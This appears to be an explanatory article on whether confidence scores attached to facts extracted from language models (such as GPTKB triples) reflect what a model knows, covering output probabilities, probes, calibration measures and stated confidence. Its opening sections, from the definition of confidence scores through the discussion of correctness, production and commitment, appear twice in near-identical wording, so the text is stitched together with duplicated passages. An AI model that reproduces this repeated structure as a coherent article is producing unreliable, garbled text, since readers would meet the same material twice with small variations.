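# Confidence Scores on Facts Recovered from Language Models: Do They Show What a Model Knows?

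## What a confidence score on a recovered fact is meant to measure

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Training on large collections of writing leaves a good deal of factual information in the model's parameters, and researchers have found ways to extract that information as separate facts. A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, attached to such a fact. Some readers take it as a measure of how far to trust the fact, and others as a measure of the model's confidence in it. A score can measure one of these well and the other poorly.

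The engineer Vannevar Bush was born in Everett, Massachusetts. Written as a fact triple (subject, relation, object), this is (Vannevar Bush, birthplace, Everett). Suppose someone recovers this triple from a model and gives it a confidence score of 0.9. The score might mean that nine in ten facts with that score are true, that the model would answer "Everett" nine times out of ten, or that the model would keep answering "Everett" however one words the question and whatever objections one raises. For famous facts, all three are often high, so they are easy to confuse.

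### How facts come out of a model

The simplest method is sentence completion. The experimenter writes "Balach Marri died in" and either looks at how the model continues or compares the probabilities it gives to a fixed list of endings. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses a fixed list for each of 7,731 facts from Wikidata, the volunteer-edited database that accompanies Wikipedia. Each candidate answer is written out as a full sentence, and the most probable sentence counts as the model's choice. The model therefore only has to give Afghanistan a higher probability than Iran and the other wrong answers, rather than produce it unaided.

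Other researchers ask a question and read the reply. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out that one reply shows rather little about what a model knows, because the output can change with the phrasing of the question and the procedure that picks the words, and because a model can produce a wrong answer while assigning a higher probability to a right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions.

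Both methods depend on somebody choosing the questions in advance. To avoid this, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built a whole knowledge base (a large collection of triples), called GPTKB, from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They first prompted the model for triples about Vannevar Bush. The model then picked out the named entities among the objects, such as MIT, and each of these became a new subject. Ten levels of this produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, for $3,500. A clean-up stage merged duplicates such as "isA" and "instanceOf". Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) describe the latest version, built mainly with GPT-5.1, in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. It holds 38.4 million triples and also separates entities that share a name, such as Munich the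 city and *Munich* the film.

That knowledge base has no confidence scores like our 0.9. Each triple contains only identifiers and labels for its subject, relation and object. In 2024 Hu and colleagues mentioned filtering by confidence only as something that "might be a way forward". The project does estimate overall accuracy. For the first version, a second language model compared 1,000 triples with web search snippets and judged 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. For the new version, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that human checkers found 94.5% of 200 triples true and 2.0% false, while an automatic check of 1,000 found 92.8% true and 0.5% false. A better model does not explain the whole gap between the versions, because the checking procedures also differ. In the 2026 automatic check, the share rated true fell to 80% when the judge was not given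 a description of the subject.

The base rate of a collection is the share of its facts that are correct. For the new GPTKB it is 0.945, so without other information, 0.945 is a reasonable confidence score for a triple drawn at random. But every other triple would get the same score, so identifying which triples are more likely to be correct requires a score that differs from fact to fact.

### The numbers inside the model

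A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, and the sum is over all tokens. Suppose that after "Vannevar Bush was born in" only three tokens matter, with invented logits of 5 for "Everett", 2.5 for "Boston" and 1 for "Chelsea". The exponentials are about 148.4, 12.2 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A score of 0.9 can arise in this way. If an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities. An output score is any confidence value computed from such probabilities, or from what the model writes about its own certainty.

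A language model turns text into logits by passing vectors of numbers through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token is called a hidden state, and it typically contains thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels, such as whether an answer is correct. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, called the probe score. Computing this score requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot do it for the commercial models behind GPTKB. Gekhman and colleagues used three models whose weights are public.

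A probe score and an output score can both be 0.9, but the probe score comes from a classifier fitted to examples of right and wrong answers, while the output score comes from the model's distribution over tokens.

### Correctness, production and commitment

Correctness is the easiest quantity to define. The claim that Vannevar Bush was born in Everett is correct if he was born there, regardless of what any language model outputs.

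Production is the chance that the model gives this answer when asked. One can estimate it by asking repeatedly, as Hu and colleagues did in 2024 when they ran the prompt for Vannevar Bush 100 times. In the largest group of similar runs, 52 of them, the model returned about 21 triples each time. Those runs contained 79 distinct triples, each of which appeared in an average of 14 of the 52 runs, or roughly a quarter. The count understates the model's consistency because a reworded triple counted as a new one. The prompt was also an open request for facts, so the model might still get a missing triple right if asked about it directly.

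A production score also applies to a particular wording, so the same answer can score low in one wording and high in another. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a reading question whose correct answer is "devoted". The model assigned that word a probability of 0.04 and assigned 0.94 to "dedicated", which means much the same.

Commitment is how stably the model holds a fact, true or false, across different wordings, challenges and inferences. Philosophers have proposed stricter criteria for belief, but stability is enough to distinguish commitment from the other two. The first GPTKB contains some hints that commitment can be weak. It lists the river Elbe several times under slightly different names, and gives its length as 1,094 km in three places and 1,091 km in two. Of its 318,000 triples that name a spouse, only 8,000 have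 a matching triple in the other direction. The spouse figure is limited evidence on its own, because the model may have left the marriage out when listing facts about the other person, but a model that held the marriage as a fact about two people ought to give it from both sides more often when asked.

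## What a confidence score on a recovered fact is meant to measure

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Training on large collections of writing leaves a good deal of factual information in the model's parameters, and researchers have found ways to extract it as separate facts. A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, attached to such a fact. Some readers take the score as a measure of how far to trust the fact, others as a measure of the model's confidence in it. A score can measure one of these well and the other poorly.

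The engineer Vannevar Bush was born in Everett, Massachusetts. Written as a fact triple (subject, relation, object), this is (Vannevar Bush, birthplace, Everett). Suppose someone recovers this triple from a model with a confidence score of 0.9. The score could mean that nine in ten facts with that score are true, that the model would answer "Everett" nine times out of ten, or that the model keeps answering "Everett" however someone words the question or objects to the answer. For famous facts, all three are often high together, so they are easy to confuse.

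### How facts come out of a model

The simplest method is sentence completion. The experimenter writes "Balach Marri died in" and looks at how the model continues, or compares a fixed list of endings. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) compare endings in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, using 7,731 facts from Wikidata, the volunteer-edited database that accompanies Wikipedia. For each fact, they write one full sentence per candidate answer and count the most probable sentence as the model's choice. The model only has to give Afghanistan a higher probability than Iran and the other wrong answers, which is easier than producing Afghanistan unaided.

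Other researchers ask the model a question and read its reply. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out that one reply is weak evidence of what a model knows. The output can change with the phrasing of the question and with the procedure that picks the words, and a model can give a wrong answer while assigning a higher probability to a right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions.

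Both methods depend on someone choosing the questions in advance. To avoid this, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built a knowledge base (a large collection of triples) out of one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Their project, GPTKB, starts by prompting the model for triples about Vannevar Bush. The model then picks out the named entities among the objects, such as MIT, and each becomes a new subject. Ten levels of this produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, for $3,500. A clean-up stage merged duplicates such as "isA" and "instanceOf". *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the latest version, built mainly with GPT-5.1. It holds 38.4 million triples and also separates entities that share a name, such as Munich the city and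 *Munich* the film.

That knowledge base has no scores like the 0.9 beside Everett. Each triple contains only identifiers and labels for its subject, relation and object. In 2024 Hu and colleagues wrote only that filtering by confidence "might be a way forward". The project does estimate the overall accuracy of its triples. For the first version, a second language model compared 1,000 triples with web search snippets and judged 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. For the new version, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that human checkers found 94.5% of 200 triples true and 2.0% false, while an automatic check of 1,000 found 92.8% true and 0.5% false. The checking procedures also differed, so a better model may not explain the whole gap between the versions. When the 2026 automatic judge was not given a description of the subject, the share it rated true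 fell to 80%.

The share of correct facts in a collection is its base rate. Someone who draws a triple at random from the new GPTKB, and has no other information, could reasonably give it the base rate of 0.945 as a confidence score. They could give every other triple the same score, which is a good reason to want scores that differ from fact to fact.

### The numbers inside the model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

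pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that after "Vannevar Bush was born in" only three tokens matter, with invented logits of 5 for "Everett", 2.5 for "Boston" and 1 for "Chelsea". The exponentials are about 148.4, 12.2 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. If an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. An output score is any confidence value computed from such probabilities or taken from what the model writes about its own certainty.

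A language model turns text into logits by passing vectors of numbers through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token is called a hidden state and typically contains thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels, such as whether an answer is correct. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, called the probe score. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot do this for the commercial models behind GPTKB. Gekhman and colleagues worked with three models whose weights are public.

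A confidence score of 0.9 can come from a probe or from the model's output. A probe is a separate classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers, while an output score is taken from the model's token probabilities or from the confidence it states in words.

### Correctness, production and commitment

The easiest target to define is correctness, for example whether Vannevar Bush was born in Everett. This depends on the world and not on any language model.

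Production is the chance that the model gives this answer when someone asks. One can estimate it by asking repeatedly, as Hu and colleagues did in 2024 when they ran the prompt for Vannevar Bush 100 times. In the largest group of similar runs, 52 in all, the model returned about 21 triples per run. These runs produced 79 distinct triples, each appearing in 14 runs on average, or roughly a quarter of the group. This understates the model's consistency, because a reworded triple counted as a new one. The prompt was also an open request for facts, so the model may have omitted triples that it would get right if asked directly.

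The probability that a model produces an answer also applies to a specific string of words, but the same fact can be worded in many ways. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a reading question whose correct answer is "devoted". The model gave "devoted" a probability of 0.04 and "dedicated", which means much the same, a probability of 0.94.

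Commitment is how stably the model holds a fact, true or false, across wordings, challenges and inferences. Philosophers have proposed stricter criteria for belief, but stability is enough to distinguish commitment from correctness and production. The first GPTKB contains some hints that commitment can be weak. It lists the river Elbe several times under slightly different names, giving the length as 1,094 km three times and 1,091 km twice. Of its 318,000 triples that name a spouse, only 8,000 have a matching triple with the two people reversed. The spouse figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since the model may have left the marriage out when listing facts about the other person, and only a direct question would show whether it can state the marriage from both sides.

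Correctness has to be assessed separately from production and commitment, because a model can be firmly committed to a falsehood. GPTKB's figure for the number of Vannevar Bush's children is wrong by one. If the model gave the same wrong number under every phrasing, repeated it when a user objected, and used it when asked how many people were in the household, production and commitment would be as high as they can be, but the fact would still be false. In a real case of confident error, Jiang and colleagues asked T5, a language model from Google, which process yields oxygen and sugar. Among four options, it put 1.00 of the probability on respiration and 0.00 on photosynthesis. One wording of the question can't show whether T5 was committed to respiration.

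A correct answer can be a lucky guess. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure mayor of Dresden may still complete "was born in" with "Dresden", because mayors often come from the towns they govern. The answer happens to be true, but the model switches to "Leipzig" when the question is reworded. The production score for "Dresden" may be high under the original wording, even though the model has hardly any commitment to that answer. Such guesses make it harder to study what models know, so Gekhman and colleagues limited their study to relations where guessing seldom works: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author.

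Some existing terms hide the difference. *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking* (2025) describes a common scheme in which knowledge is "prompt-agnostic" if the model answers correctly under any phrasing, "prompt-sensitive" if it answers correctly only under some, and "unanswerable" if no phrasing works. The scheme considers stability across wordings only for correct answers. The label "unanswerable" therefore covers both a model that gives the same wrong birthplace every time and one that gives a different wrong birthplace every time, although the first is much more committed to its answer.

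### Calibration and ranking

When researchers evaluate a score, they usually ask about its calibration or its ranking. Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. In the standard illustration, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 each, and about 80 should turn out right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every value p:

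P(correct | score = p) = p

No finite collection of facts allows a direct check at every p, so in practice one groups facts with similar scores into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) uses bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

In this formula, nₘ is the number of facts in bin m, n is the total number of facts, accₘ is the share of facts in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is the average score of all facts in the bin. The best possible result is zero.

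Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, found several faults in this measure. Neural networks tend to give very high confidences, so the top one or two bins can determine nearly the whole result. Errors can also cancel within a bin. For example, a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 might contain ten facts scored 0.81, all correct, and ten scored 0.89, of which seven are correct. The bin's accuracy (17 in 20) and average score are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero, even though each group's score differs from its accuracy by 0.19.

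Their remedy, the adaptive calibration error (ACE), sets the bin boundaries so that every bin contains the same number of facts. The original formula also averages over all the classes that a classifier can choose from. Where each fact has a single score, for the top answer only, it reduces to

ACE = (1/R) · Σᵣ |accᵣ − confᵣ|

with R the number of bins. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls this top-answer version adaptive ECE, so the names do not always match from one publication to the next. Kissling and colleagues use 20 bins and count an ACE below 0.1 as well calibrated. Equal-count bins are narrow where scores are crowded, which makes cancellation less likely without ruling it out.

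The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the score sᵢ of a fact and its label yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct fact and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. The Brier score mixes calibration with other things, among them how well the scores separate correct facts from incorrect ones.

Ranking quality depends only on whether correct facts score higher than incorrect ones, not on the numerical values of the scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct fact scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counted as half.

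AUROC = (pairs in which the correct fact scores higher + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect fact

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct fact scores higher than every incorrect one, and random scores would give 0.5. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge in a similar way, as the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs that a score ranks correctly, but they compare answers to the same question. AUROC over a collection of triples mostly compares answers to different questions, so a score can do well just by being high for easy relations and low for hard ones.

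### Two small cases

Two hypothetical methods score the same 100 facts, of which 60 are correct. The first gives every fact a score of 0.6. The second gives the correct facts 0.99 and the incorrect ones 0.98.

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the facts scored 0.6 are correct, but it is useless for deciding which facts to keep. All 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a correct and an incorrect fact are tied, so AUROC is 0.5.

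When every true fact scores 0.99 and every false one scores 0.98, all 2,400 pairs of a true and a false fact are in the right order, so AUROC is 1. But calibration is very poor. The average score is 0.986 although only 60% of the facts are true, and most people would read the false facts' score as near-certainty.

| Measure | All facts scored 0.6 | Correct 0.99, incorrect 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.386 |
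| ACE, five equal-count bins | 0 (ties kept in one bin) | 0.398 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.384 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The constant gets the better Brier score, even though the other method sorts the facts perfectly. The other method is also easier to repair. Anyone with some labelled facts could discover that 0.99 means true and 0.98 means false, and relabel the scores accordingly. Relabelling can't help the constant, because it assigns the same number to every fact. Shared scores are also the reason for the table's note on ties. Equal-count bins make little sense when many facts have the same score, and Kissling and colleagues leave out ACE for a score that takes only a few distinct values.

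The base rate also affects these numbers. If only triples judged true count as correct, assigning a confidence of 0.945 to every triple in the new GPTKB would give a Brier score of about 0.05 on the human-checked sample. Assigning 0.31 to every triple in the first GPTKB would give about 0.21. These constant values contain no information about individual triples, so a low Brier score needs to be compared with what the base rate alone would achieve.

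### What the measures leave out

ECE, ACE, the Brier score and AUROC, as defined above, all compare confidence scores with the correctness of the facts, using either a label for each fact or the accuracy of a bin. None of them measures how the model behaves when someone rewords the question or disputes the answer, so a good result does not by itself show that the model is committed to its answers.

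A score could measure commitment perfectly and still fail every test. Suppose a model is fully committed to all 100 facts from the two cases, including the 40 false ones. An ideal commitment score would be 1 for each fact, which gives an ECE of 0.4 and an AUROC of 0.5. A researcher who looked only at those figures would reject the score. Conversely, a clerk with a good encyclopedia could give each true fact a 1 and each false fact a 0. Those scores would have a perfect ECE of 0 and a perfect AUROC of 1, even though the clerk never examined the model.

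Real scores do draw on the model, but the clerk's case is a reason to be careful with words such as "self-aware", which Kissling and colleagues use for models whose confidence matches their accuracy. Across the models they tested, calibration error tended to be lower where accuracy was higher. They themselves take this as a sign that calibration improves mainly because models get more facts right, not because their confidence is better aligned with accuracy.

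## Confidence computed from the model's output probabilities

The most direct output score for a recovered fact is the probability of the answer's own words. Let x be the text before the answer and y₁, …, y_L the answer's L tokens. The sequence probability is then

P(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the answer's probability, called the log-likelihood, which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. Log-likelihoods are zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer.

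### Long answers and rare words

Each extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to score low whether or not they are true. After the same text, "Everett, Massachusetts" can't score higher than "Everett" unless the score also includes a marker for the end of the answer. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models trained in the usual way favour short outputs and frequent words. A true answer that names an obscure village may therefore score lower than a false one that names a big city.

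Length normalisation replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean:

P_norm(y | x) = P(y | x)^(1/L)

Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.5, and a rival answer has three tokens with probability 0.7 each. The rival has a lower sequence probability, 0.34, but a higher normalised score, 0.7. Normalising can also overstate confidence, because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. If the first token has probability 0.1 and the next three have 0.99 each, the model produces the whole answer about one time in ten, yet the normalised score is 0.56.

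### Several wordings of one answer

A model that would nearly always name Everett may split that probability between "Everett", "Everett, Massachusetts" and "He was born in Everett", so no single string shows how likely the answer is. The obvious remedy is to add up the strings that mean the same:

P(answer | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over all wordings y of the answer

Jiang and colleagues approximated this sum in 2020. They translated each candidate answer into German and back, kept the five most frequent results and added their probabilities. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.057 to 0.051 on one group of multiple-choice tests and from 0.144 to 0.122 on a harder group. The ECE stayed at 0.114 on tests where the model had to pick its answer out of a passage.

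Sampling gives a more complete estimate. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw many replies to each question and use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer. The score is the share of replies that give the most common answer. If 70 of 100 replies name Paris, however they word it, the score is 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues found this score well calibrated for base models, which are trained only to predict text, when the models answered in a word or a sentence. But the method needs many replies per fact, and it relies on the second model to judge which answers mean the same thing.

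### Confidence within a list of candidates

Closed-set confidence compares a fixed list of candidate answers. If candidate i has log-likelihood ℓᵢ, the score is the top candidate's share of the total:

C_closed = maxᵢ exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Dividing each candidate answer's probability by the total for all candidates applies the softmax function to whole answers instead of tokens. Suppose three possible birthplaces for Vannevar Bush have log-likelihoods of −10, −11 and −13. Relative to the largest, their exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.050, which add up to 1.418, so the top answer's share is 1 / 1.418, or 0.71. Adding a fourth candidate with a log-likelihood of −10.2 increases the sum by 0.819, and the top answer's share falls to 1 / 2.236, or 0.45. The model still gives the top answer the same probability, e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045.

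If the fourth candidate is a different town, the lower score is better because the shorter list left out a serious rival. If it is another wording of the top answer, the drop is misleading, and adding the scores for the two wordings would give 0.81. Listing only unlikely alternatives also inflates confidence. If the candidate at −13 were the only rival, the top answer would get 0.95.

Jiang and colleagues used closed-set confidence to test whether language models "know when they know", and concluded emphatically that they do not. They focused on T5 and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question answering. UnifiedQA answered 77% of one group of multiple-choice questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.095, and 44% of a harder group, with an ECE of 0.222. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. Extra training to score the correct candidate above the others lowered the ECEs to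 0.057 and 0.144, and also improved calibration in BART and GPT-2.

Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reported a more favourable result. The study tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each question listed the answer options by letter, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, and calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. Each letter is a single token, so the length and wording of the options no longer matter. Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the model sees the options first, since otherwise the probability of one answer is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

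Labeling the candidate answers with letters doesn't help with choosing them, though. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse. A triple from an open-ended collection such as GPTKB comes without a list of alternatives, so anyone who wants a closed-set score for it has to invent one.

### Margins and paraphrases on 7,731 facts

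Kissling and colleagues compared closed-set confidence with several alternatives on their 7,731 Wikidata facts, which cover 60 relations. In 46 of these relations, different subjects can share an answer, and facts have an average of 6.5 candidate answers. In the other 14, each answer belongs to a single subject, and each fact has 60 candidates. Every relation has five sentence templates, three from an earlier benchmark called BEAR and two that the researchers generated with ChatGPT.

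The comparison includes causal models, which predict each token from the tokens before it, and masked models such as BERT, which predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Masked models define no probability for a whole sentence, so Kissling and colleagues hid one token at a time and added up the results:

PLL(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | the rest of the sentence)

This is a pseudo-log-likelihood. (When a word has several tokens, the method also hides the later ones, which would otherwise give the word away.)

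The paper is inconsistent about how many models it covers. The abstract gives 21 causal and 8 masked models, and the appendix lists the same 29. The different counts in the introduction (23) and methods section (16) may be left over from earlier drafts. The main results table has 25 rows because it omits four GPT-2 models.

One alternative to closed-set confidence is the margin between the two largest shares:

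C_margin = (largest share) − (second-largest share)

In the example above, the margin is 0.71 − 0.26 = 0.45 with three candidates and 0.45 − 0.37 = 0.08 with four. Adding a close rival lowers the margin more than it lowers closed-set confidence.

Another is the paraphrase average. The researchers run all five templates, pick a final answer ŷ and compute

C_average = (1/5) · Σᵢ C_closed(yᵢ), summed over the templates whose answer yᵢ is ŷ

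Templates that give a different answer count as zero in the average. If four templates give Everett with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fifth gives Boston, the average for Everett is 3.2 / 5 = 0.64. The table shows the adaptive calibration error (ACE) for five of the models. It includes an entropy score, which also uses all five templates.

| Model | Accuracy | Closed-set | Margin | Paraphrase average | Entropy |
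|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 62.2% | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.433 |
| gemma-7b | 62.4% | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.172 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | 51.0% | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.371 |
| opt-6.7b | 42.8% | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| BERT-base (masked) | 18.1% | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.218 | 0.129 |

Closed-set confidence was too high for nearly every model. Both the margin and the paraphrase average helped, perhaps partly because they lower the scores. A margin can never exceed the closed-set confidence it comes from, and each template that favors a different answer pulls the average down.

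A second test set, Wiki-FACTOR, supports this reading. Each item has one true and three false continuations of a passage. According to the paper's text, the margin beats closed-set confidence for every model on this set, but the paper's table shows the opposite for the newer gemma-3 and Qwen3.5 models. For Qwen3.5-9B, the ACE is 0.284 with closed-set confidence and 0.544 with the margin. These figures are consistent with scores that were already too low and that the margin lowered further.

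Some of the paraphrase average's advantage may come from which answers the method keeps. Kissling and colleagues say that when the templates disagree, they keep the answer with the lowest closed-set confidence. A single dissenting template can then supply the final answer, with a score of at most 0.2. Such an answer is probably wrong, and a low score on a wrong answer counts as good calibration. The scores do seem useful for filtering. When the researchers discarded gemma-7b's answers with a paraphrase average below 0.1, they lost less than 30% of the facts, and accuracy on the rest rose by about 15 percentage points.

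BERT-base's poor results are only partly due to its low accuracy. GPT-2 medium, a causal model, gets almost the same share of facts right (18.4%), but its Brier score with the margin is 0.179, compared with 0.276 for BERT-base. With the paraphrase average, GPT-2 medium scores 0.110 and BERT-base 0.205. Five other pairs of models with similar accuracy show the same pattern. Kissling and colleagues think the main cause is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which is good enough to pick the right candidate but isn't a real probability for the sentence.

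#### Why longer lists helped

Kissling and colleagues tested how the number of candidates affects closed-set confidence by sampling shorter lists from the relations with 60 candidates. As a list grows, confidence falls because more candidates share the total probability, and accuracy falls because there are more ways to be wrong. Calibration improves only if confidence falls faster than accuracy. This clearly happened for causal models with fewer than a billion parameters. For Qwen3.5-4B and BERT-base, accuracy fell faster at first, so the calibration error rose before it fell. For larger causal models and masked models, calibration stopped improving beyond 15 to 20 candidates.

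List length also accounts for much of the difference in ACE between the two test sets. The causal models' average ACE was 0.213 on the Wikidata facts and 0.475 on Wiki-FACTOR. When the researchers cut the Wikidata lists to five candidates, models with similar accuracy had similar ACEs on both sets. GPT-2 large had an ACE of 0.33 on the Wikidata facts, opt-6.7b had 0.323 on Wiki-FACTOR, and each got about 49% of answers right. An ACE from a four-option test is therefore a poor guide to how well calibrated the same model's scores would be with sixty options.

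#### Why the entropy score failed on larger models

The entropy score is supposed to be high when the templates agree. For each distinct answer, Kissling and colleagues average the closed-set confidence of the templates that chose it, then rescale these averages so that they add up to 1. With qⱼ as the rescaled value for answer j,

C_entropy = 1 + Σⱼ qⱼ · log qⱼ

Kissling and colleagues don't explain why it did badly on many larger models, but one reason may be that the formula's averaging discards the number of templates that produced each answer. If four templates produce Everett and one produces Boston, all with similar confidence, each town gets q = 0.5. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.31, the same as for a three-to-two split. Three equally confident answers give a score below zero. Low scores suit a model that gets 18% of facts right, but 0.31 is far too low for a more accurate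 model whenever the majority answer is kept and is true.

Accuracy alone can't explain these errors, because gemma-7b is as accurate as Llama-3.1-8B, yet its entropy score has an ACE of 0.172 against Llama's 0.433. The models with the largest errors are all instruction-tuned and gemma-7b is not, but they also differ from it in many other ways.

### Asking the model whether an answer is true

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, scores an answer without the list of rival answers that closed-set scores need. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer, and a request to choose whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of the option for "True". Since the model replies with a single token, a long answer has no built-in disadvantage, and probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer.

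P(True) has other weaknesses. The models in the 2022 study tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers, and their scores were less well calibrated without solved examples in the prompt. Showing a model many of its own alternative answers before it judged one helped considerably. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a related effect in chat models, which are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than as the user's.

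Some of the probability may also go to tokens other than the two options. Suppose "True" gets 0.30, "False" gets 0.10 and the remaining 0.60 goes to openings such as "The statement". P(True) is then 0.30, even though the model favours "True" three to one. A common correction divides by the two options alone:

P(True)_norm = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

This gives 0.75 in the example. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on true and false statements in eight languages. Normalising P(True) raised the average AUROC from 0.591 to 0.694 and lowered the ECE from 0.339 to 0.206.

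### Stated confidence, and the problem of comparing it

A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. In 2023, Tian and colleagues published a widely used prompt that asks for the best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". This method doesn't require access to token probabilities. In their experiments, stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers, but other researchers have since found that token probabilities are better for less common questions.

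Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that such comparisons depend heavily on how one measures the token probabilities. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. Each model answered with the 2023 prompt, and Kim and Kang kept its answer, its stated confidence and the judgement of whether the answer was right. They then computed the length-normalised probability of that same answer after different preceding texts, including the bare question and the full prompt that had produced the answer.

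| Average over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the token probability read after the bare question, but a lower one than the token probability read after the original prompt. Average ECE is nearly the same for both prompts, but it changes greatly in individual combinations. The mean token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so scores that had mostly been too low became too high, and whether that improved ECE depended on the model's accuracy. Under each measure, changing the prompt reversed which score was better in 8 of the 20 combinations, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same effect.

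Kim and Kang then changed the prompt piece by piece. Most of the improvement in ranking came from an instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the AUROC of the token probability from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability hardly affected the ranking. The short-guess instruction probably helped because it reduced competition between wordings of the same answer. After a bare question, a chat model may well begin with a full sentence, and the probability of "Everett" as the first word then reflects the model's style as well as its knowledge. Results from a multiple-choice version, where the model only had to give a letter, fit this explanation, since changing the prompt made little difference to calibration for four of the five models.

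The token probability is also higher for answers that the prompt itself produced. Kim and Kang compared each model's answers from two different prompts. After the bare question, the two sets of answers scored almost alike, but after the prompt that had produced one of the sets, that set scored 0.187 higher on average. This problem affects anyone scoring GPTKB triples, because the triples come from a prompt that asks for long lists of facts. Scoring them after "Vannevar Bush was born in" would measure their probabilities after a prompt that didn't produce them.

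The rule for marking answers can affect how stated confidence compares with token probability. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. When they required an exact match, the difference in ECE between the two measures changed by 0.181 on average after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.

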